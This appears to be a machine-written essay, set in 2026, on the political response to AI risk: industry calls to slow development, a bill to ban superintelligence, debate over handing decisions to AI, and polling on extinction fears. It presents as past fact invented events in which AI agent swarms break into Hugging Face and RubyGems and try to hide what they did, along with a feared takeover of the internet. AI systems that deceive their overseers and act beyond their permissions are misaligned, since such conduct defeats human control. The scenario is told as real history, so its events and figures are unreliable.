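By the end of that week, legislators were begging Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session so they could act on AI. On Friday 11 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also hit RubyGems, which stores code for the whole software industry, but called their activity there benign. The next day, Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun* (2026) described worries about the end of civilisation boiling over in offices and around dinner tables.

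*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives a timeline of Saturday 12 September. At 10 a.m. Washington time, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. An hour later Musk, who had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, quoted it and wrote, "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", but that the details needed working through.

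Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says two things convinced him. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, as Good had predicted in 1965. The other was the Hugging Face incident. He thinks a more capable swarm, no worse aligned than that one, could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

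He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company lets outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside it with much the same access as an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that OpenAI did too, and that the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. METR's October assessment of Anthropic gives an idea of what outsiders can learn from this kind of access. Anthropic's redactions to it suggest how much the public may still not see.

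Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compares studying alignment on them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He is probably right about the research, and the same argument was the best excuse for neglecting the subject before 2015. But the signatories of the pause letter mainly wanted time to write shared safety rules, and companies could have started on those in 2023 even with weak models.

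His plan also has a problem with time. He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable, but he says that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead, because otherwise Chinese projects will pull ahead. If the lead is eight months, American companies could give up a total of eight months before they had to race again. Unless the lead is much longer than that, most of the time has to come from the third step, an agreement with China, which is the hardest to get. Berkowitz notes that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart.

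The executives may not have agreed on much beyond the word "pace". Altman said progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Berkowitz wanted to see whether they could agree on what "slow" means and then follow through. Musk's agreement is especially hard to interpret, because three weeks later he called the spread of superintelligence to the stars a success for a "biological bootloader". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

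Amodei returned to the subject two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He says the risk depends on how carefully people train, inspect and govern AI systems. This is compatible with Hubinger's estimate, because a forecast can include a guess about how careful people will be. But the estimate should change if people become more or less careful.

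### Trump's answer

On Sunday 13 September, reporters asked Trump at his golf course in Ireland whether the AI industry should slow down or face more regulation. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals* quotes his reply that "very negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen". He said "we could put guardrails" but wanted the United States to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins".

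He spoke more strongly at the United Nations on 22 September. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, reports that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and announced that its official name was now "super intelligence". He also said that the people now claiming AI will kill us all had previously said global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Less than an hour earlier, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had told the same meeting that "life-and-death decisions must never be surrendered to machines". Guterres had a new report from a UN scientific panel warning of a slight but real chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm.

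Trump's comparison is poor. Borenstein traces the 12 years to a 2018 UN report about the danger of passing an agreed limit on warming, which is very different from everybody dying. The recent AI warnings also came from people who build AI, not from climate scientists. Failed forecasts do give people a reason to ask for evidence, but Trump could have cited better examples from AI, such as Yudkowsky's old prediction about nanotechnology.

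His argument that whoever wins AI wins depends on the winner being able to control what it has built. Amodei and Hubinger doubt that anyone yet knows how to ensure this. If they are right, a country could win the race and lose control of its own AI.

### What the bill would ban

Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September. It would pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to release advanced systems. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

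The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that is capable enough to plan and carry out "the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". This definition therefore covers machines that could take over without killing anyone, a possibility that the 2023 extinction statement did not mention.

Developers may not know what a system can do until they have trained it, which was also a difficulty for the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The bill tries to deal with this by also banning any system that shows warning signs, such as helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, or modifying its own functions (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Companies would also have to submit plans before starting development.

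Deception is an awkward test because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had already tried to hide what they did. Taken literally, the ban might cover existing models, so the department would have to decide how much deception should trigger it.

The definition also fits a deliberate takeover by a machine much better than it fits gradual disempowerment, which can happen without any system planning it. A law against dangerous systems would not prevent gradual disempowerment unless the new department also limited how much work and authority institutions gave to safe systems.

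Some current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar said others, including people in the industry, objected to a compulsory pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department to pursue such an agreement. Sanders recalled that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev.

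Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, said strong AI laws had become much more likely, though they would still need Trump's signature.

### What drove the attention?

Alarm about AI rose very quickly in the second week of September. A good explanation has to cover both why people were worried and why their alarm rose that week.

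| Possible cause | When | What it explains best |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents during security tests | Late July to 11 September | Why politicians and executives took the danger seriously |
| Warnings from insiders | 8 and 9 September | Why attention rose so suddenly |
| Anger over jobs and data centres | Growing well before September | Why people distrusted the companies |
| The midterm elections | 3 November | Why politicians responded so quickly |
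| New results in mathematics | The most famous ones came in October and November | Very little about September |

Coxon's resignation fits the timing best. CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026) says the American debate intensified after warnings from two Anthropic researchers, and Futrelle says Coxon prompted a new round of demands in Washington.

When insiders warned the public about AI, their employers had already voiced alarm. Anthropic had called in early June for AI companies to slow or suspend development, and Altman had said in late July that they might need to slow down. But Coxon denied that the companies were acting responsibly, and Hubinger's reply then made it hard to dismiss Coxon as one unhappy employee.

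But researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, including Hinton in 2023, so a resignation alone doesn't explain the reaction. The incidents probably explain the difference. Sanders and Casar were talking about companies losing control before Coxon posted anything. Amodei gives the largest incident as one of his two reasons, and Coxon told Mills that the incidents had made the danger evident. This is good evidence about why these people acted, but weaker evidence about the millions who read Coxon's posts, since nobody recorded what they already knew.

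Anger about jobs and data centres had been growing for a long time, so it can't explain why the alarm broke out in one particular week, but it may have made people readier to believe the worst about AI companies. Casar had argued earlier in the year that AI would make "a few billionaires into trillionaires" and millions of Americans poorer. People who already agreed would have needed little persuading that AI companies were also reckless, though this is a guess.

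Coxon and Hubinger weren't running for office, but the election helps to explain the response in Washington. Berkowitz observes that, 51 days before the vote, legislators realised they could benefit politically by cracking down. Possible 2028 presidential candidates also hurried to show concern. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed an executive order on AI oversight, and Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, announced a plan to regulate AI.

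Of the possible causes of the public's alarm, AI's progress in mathematics has the weakest evidence. On 11 September, three days after Coxon's posts, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which accepts that AI can now solve major problems. OpenAI did not release its proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory until 26 October, and AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. Coxon did write that AI would soon "revolutionize any field overnight", and he may have been thinking of mathematics. Results from before his posts may well have alarmed researchers like him, but there is no good evidence that they alarmed the public.

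### Was the alarm marketing, or a campaign?

The Associated Press notes that sceptics have long suspected companies of talking about the dangers of AI to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He told Mills that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owns shares in OpenAI, and could benefit if frightening talk raises the value of every AI company. But publicly accusing a company of gambling with everybody's lives would be an unlikely way to raise its share price.

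The suspicion is stronger in Amodei's case. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. It was also preparing to go public and boasting of a possible $30 trillion market. A company in the lead has less to lose than its rivals if everyone slows down together. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

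This is a good argument for laws that companies don't write, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented. Casar similarly argues that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each firm's own tolerance for risk. Karpf and Coxon agree on the main point, that private companies should not decide how fast to go.

Late on 12 September, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that the whole thing was a bid for "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves, or "an election-season psyop".

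Anthropic has not clearly passed this test. The step it took on its own lets outsiders observe its work but doesn't slow that work down. The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic in October doesn't suggest a slowdown either, though METR's team had started work before the essay appeared. Altman did give something up when he said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public this year because it had too much safety work to do.

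The test isn't entirely fair, however. A company that was only pretending to worry would keep going, but so would a frightened company that expected less careful rivals to overtake it. That is why Amodei wants companies to slow down together, though he says some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government help. Sacks was therefore daring the companies to slow down on their own, which they say they can't do.

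Trump's "very negative forces" and Sacks's "psyop" also suggest that somebody organised the alarm. People did openly organise some of it. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition asking the government to help "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Sanders and Steve Bannon, who agree on little else, attended the same conference on AI in Washington. OpenAI had published its own proposals for national rules days before Amodei's essay. The four rivals agreed within nine hours, so they may well have talked beforehand.

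But campaigners had been organising since at least the pause letter of 2023 without setting off anything on this scale, so organisation alone doesn't explain what happened in September. We also can't judge whether the warning is true from the fact that people organised to spread it, since doctors organised campaigns against smoking and cigarettes did cause cancer.

Critics also complain that the alarm distracts people from the power companies already have by directing their attention to an imaginary catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign in their experiments that such stories displace readers' other worries. The politicians who pressed hardest for the ban were also working on present harms. Sanders was the first member of Congress to call for a halt to building data centres, and in June he had proposed a public fund paid for by a one-time tax on the shares of the largest AI companies.

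The complaint has more force against the companies. While a chief executive is answering questions about rogue swarms, he doesn't have to answer questions about electricity bills or lost jobs. He also gets to look like a responsible person, although his own company built the thing he is warning about.

### From extinction to handing over decisions

The claims that spread furthest in September were about extinction. Coxon and Hubinger both wrote that AI could kill everyone, and Trump mocked that claim at the United Nations. People also talked about replacement, usually without using the word. Cotra wrote about a takeover, and Amodei about losing control. Sanders asked whether we really want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control". Coxon predicted that AI systems would soon "acquire real power and resources", but that was much less memorable than his line about AI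 killing us all.

In November the public argument shifted to replacement that people would choose. On 25 November Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The article also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, and Altman spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

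These employees need not be successionists. Some people, such as the supporters of "handover" whom Teslo met in San Francisco, want AI to make the decisions because they think people would live better that way. Letting AI decide would still be replacement, even if everyone had agreed to it, unless people could take the decisions back.

Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026) gives Amodei's answer. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

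The distinction is clear enough for the car, because the passenger chooses the destination and can change it on the way, so they lose nothing important by letting a machine steer. It is less clear when a hospital lets an AI system choose which patient gets the next liver. That task is life-critical, but the choice also depends on whether a young parent should come before an older person who has waited longer. If elected officials settle that question and the machine applies their answer, people are still governing. If the machine works out its own answer because its results are better, it has started to govern, at least in that hospital.

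A country that hands tasks to machines one at a time could also end up governed by them without ever voting for it. Amodei's condition that AI stay subject to democratic processes is meant to prevent this, and it would rule out any handover that voters could not reverse. But it works only while voters and their representatives understand enough to overrule the machines and could manage without them.

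## What surveys of the public and of researchers show

In September 2026 large majorities of Americans told pollsters that AI might threaten humanity. It is harder to say how much opinion had changed because, as Our World in Data points out, comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI is rare. The best evidence comes from pollsters who have asked the same question for several years.

### Two repeated questions

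In 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent said they were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned. YouGov has repeated the question in later polls. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally.

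| Year | YouGov: very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | Pew: more concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | 37% |
| 2022 | – | 38% |
| 2023 | 46%, then 43% in November | 52% |
| 2024 | – | 51% |
| 2025 | 37% in March, 43% in June | 50% |
| 2026 | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives | 52% |

The November 2023 figure comes from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), and the next two come from YouGov (2025). Fear of extinction didn't grow in the two years after the warnings of 2023. The rise from March to June 2025 may be partly chance. The June poll had 1,112 respondents and a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March poll was similar, the margin of error on the change is nearly 6 points, which is the size of the change itself.

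Liberals are the clear exception. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of them were concerned in 2023 and 61 per cent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 per cent to 44. A 19-point rise is too large to be sampling error in a poll of ordinary size. But if about a quarter of adults are liberals, the rise adds only about 5 points to the national figure. Most of it probably came after June 2025, when the national figure was still below its starting level. Party politics may be part of the explanation, since Trump was dismissing the danger, but the figures can't show that.

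In Pew's series, by contrast, nearly all of the rise in worry came between December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and early August 2023, after the pause letter and the extinction statement. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that only adults under 30 have become steadily more worried since then, with the share who are worried rising from 42 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults for the latest round on 22–28 June, too early to show any effect of the summer's incidents.

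Someone can be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life without having thought about extinction. They may be worried about work. In Pew's latest survey, 71 per cent of respondents expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years.

Answers to other repeated survey questions have moved in different directions. Gallup (2026), in its yearly survey with Bentley University, found that attitudes to AI improved for two years, then cooled in 2026. YouGov found that the share of Americans who expected AI to be bad for society rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025.

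### The polls of September 2026

Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* on 13–15 September, the week after Coxon's resignation. Asked whether advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 17 per cent thought it "almost certain", 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). In total, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Another 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). About half thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, and 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing.

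CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38 per cent of adults were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, which together make up the widely quoted 73 per cent.

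Quinnipiac also found that 52 per cent of people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent worried more about autonomous AI agents. Many of the 73 per cent may therefore have been thinking mainly of terrorists or hostile governments. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53 per cent, little changed from March, so the September alarm hardly affected what people expected from AI day to day, even if it changed their view of the distant future.

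People's answers about what to do about AI depend heavily on the options they are given. In the *Politico* poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause development and 31 per cent wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent chose slowing down. CBS News concluded that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. Many people who choose a pause over continuing would apparently prefer something in between.

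### Why the figures don't make a trend

The magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. If we compare this with the two September figures, fear of AI seems to have risen from 27 per cent to 63 and then 73 in four months.

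But imagine a hundred people who never change their minds during those months:

| People | Chance they give of AI wiping out humanity | Is it likely? | Is there at least a moderate risk? | Are they concerned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 60% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 36 | 10% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 1% | No | No | Yes |
| 27 | Almost none | No | No | No |
| Total "yes" | | 27 | 63 | 73 |

Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent would say it is unlikely, but could also reasonably call it at least a moderate risk. Someone who puts it at 1 per cent might call the risk small and still be concerned because they have children.

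The groups in the table are invented to match the polls, so they show only that the three figures could have come from people whose opinions never changed. September's news probably changed some minds, but we can't work out how many by subtracting 27 from 63.

Two polls aren't necessarily comparable just because they use the same word, either. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53 per cent said somewhat or very likely, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Eight months later *The Argument* got 27 per cent. Fear very probably didn't halve in that time, since AI kept improving and no repeated question showed such a drop. Some people may think AI could destroy humanity without killing everyone, for example by ruining civilisation, and registered voters are not the same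 group as adults.

Figures for how many people are "concerned" are also hard to compare. In the same month, Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent of all adults were concerned, and YouGov found that 61 per cent of liberals and 44 per cent of conservatives were. But Quinnipiac asked about systems that "could potentially threaten" survival, while YouGov asked about AI that "will cause" the end of the human race, and it is much easier to worry about a potential threat than a certain one.

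Even the gap between the parties depends on the question. In the *Politico* poll, 70 per cent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 per cent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. A few days later, 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Most people in both parties seem to accept that there is a risk, but the parties differ much more about how serious it is.

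### Do pollsters ask about replacement?

None of these pollsters asked whether machines will take control from living humans. Someone who expects people to live comfortably under the rule of machines could truthfully answer in every poll that they aren't worried about extinction.

The Yahoo News survey came closest to asking about replacement. 63 per cent thought it likely that AI would become so advanced that humans could no longer control it, and 53 per cent thought it likely to destroy humanity. At least one adult in ten must therefore have thought loss of control likely but not destruction. Loss of control still isn't quite replacement, because a machine could escape human control without ruling people.

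There is also some evidence on whether the public expects machines to become more capable than people. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US citizens between 31 March and 2 April how AI would compare with professionals at various jobs in a decade. Thirty-seven per cent thought it would be better at creating software, but only 17 per cent thought so of writing legislation, 14 per cent of running a business and 13 per cent of judging court cases. Since few expected AI to become better than people at making decisions, many of those who fear extinction may be picturing a weapon or an accident rather than a successor.

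### Agreeing with a warning and caring about it

AI had low salience in *The Argument*'s poll, meaning that few voters ranked it high among their concerns. Only 6 per cent put it among their top two issues. Although 27 per cent of voters thought that AI was likely to cause human extinction, only about 2 per cent of voters both thought this and put AI in their top two.

People can call a danger likely and still give it low priority for several ordinary reasons. A man may believe that he will probably die of heart disease and still spend the week worrying about his rent. A voter who thinks no politician can do anything about AI has little reason to rank it highly. Other people may say "likely" to a pollster without having thought about the question, and the percentages count them together with people who mean it.

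SmarterArticles offers two more signs of indifference, but both are weaker than they look. Health care topped Gallup's March 2026 survey of national worries, and AI was absent because it wasn't one of the sixteen set categories Gallup measured. The largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety drew only about 300 people, who marched through King's Cross in London on 28 February. The post suggests that the low turnout shows people ignored the September alarm, but the march took place more than six months before it.

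The election is a better test. About 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That leaves at most about 3 in 10 for AI and all other issues combined. According to Transformer's analysis, AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, though campaign groups that favour AI safety did well and the industry's groups did badly.

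Voters did have strong views about things close to home. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities opposed building data centres in their own community. Jain notices a similar pattern with jobs. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most common. He thinks people treat danger as theoretical until they see it in their own lives.

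If he is right, salience could rise very fast. He compares the situation to the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights in the United States. Polls had long shown that this would be unpopular, but until it happened they gave little idea of how much it would hurt Republicans. The 6 per cent may already be out of date, since *The Argument* polled voters before the summer's incidents.

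### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of experts began partly because people disagreed about whether anyone serious was worried. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, write that some people expected superintelligent AI within a few decades, while others ignored the subject or considered it science fiction. The median expert in their survey gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

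The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, whose lead researcher, Katja Grace, ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2016 survey covered 1,634 researchers who had published at a leading conference the year before. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that most of those who answered expected high-level machine intelligence within a century.

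Grace, Stewart and colleagues reported the much larger 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading venues, offering each person $50, and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 per cent. They divided some of these researchers at random into three groups and asked each group for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", wording the cause differently for each.

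| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The median is the middle answer, so a median of 5 per cent means that half the researchers gave 5 per cent or more, not that 5 per cent of researchers expect extinction. The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high numbers. Five researchers who answered 0, 1, 5, 15 and 60 per cent would have a median of 5 and a mean of 16.2.

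The researchers' answers in the last row of the table are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way that advances in AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Yet the median estimate for losing control was twice as high, as it had also been in 2022. Perhaps a specific scenario seems more likely because it is easier to imagine. The public may do something similar. When another YouGov survey asked about "a technology" ending the human race, 41 per cent were concerned, no more than had been concerned about AI alone in June 2025.

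Wording can matter far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the wording of the question, and were much lower when the question also gave the odds of some other rare events. Researchers are more used to numbers, but the 5 per cent figure is still not a measurement.

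Researchers have also been poor at forecasting AI's progress. In 2023 they thought it would take about 22 years for AI to prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. Within three years, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accepted that AI could solve major problems. That error was about capability, so it doesn't show that researchers' estimates of danger are too low. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, while their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe stayed at 5 per cent.

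The other worry is that 85 per cent of the researchers didn't answer, and those who did may have been unusually anxious. Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague to avoid this, and found no sign of a large bias where they checked. Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard gave an average answer of 50.5 per cent to a similar question before it began. However, they had chosen to spend an evening on existential risk, while the researchers had agreed to a paid survey about the future of AI.

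*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey on the reasons behind researchers' views. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies, about a tenth of them from safety researchers. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Field found two clusters of opinion. People in one see AI as a tool that we can always turn off, while those in the other think of future AIs as more like species than tools, much as Butler did.

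The people who worried least also knew least about the arguments. Sixty-three per cent of the whole sample either had never heard of instrumental convergence, Bostrom's idea that power helps with almost any goal, or knew only the name. Field concludes that better explanations would help. They may, but people who think a subject is nonsense don't usually read up on it, so their doubts may be why they know so little about it.

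Newer figures are scarce. AI Impacts' *FAQ* said in October 2025 that the results of the 2024 survey were coming soon. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compared 241 AI models' answers to the question with human answers still taken from the 2023 survey. The models learned from human writing, which probably includes many reports of these surveys, so their answers are hardly independent evidence.

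### Was the view really rare among researchers?

By 2023 it was not rare for researchers to take the danger seriously. Depending on the wording, between 41 and 51 per cent of the researchers who responded gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. Even if every researcher who did not respond would have given a lower chance, about 6 per cent of the field, or over a thousand people, would still have given at least 10 per cent. There are no comparable figures for 2009, when the AAAI panel reported its scepticism.

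Few of the researchers surveyed in 2023 thought catastrophe was likely. Sixty-eight per cent thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, and only about one in ten put the chance of outcomes as bad as extinction at 25 per cent or more. They seem to have been much less pessimistic than American voters in 2026, 27 per cent of whom called extinction likely. The survey of researchers can't show how many expected replacement, because its question combined extinction with disempowerment.

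The view's reputation may have come partly from what researchers thought of others who held it. In the same survey, 55 per cent said people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher who privately put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent had good reason to expect colleagues to think he had misunderstood his own field.
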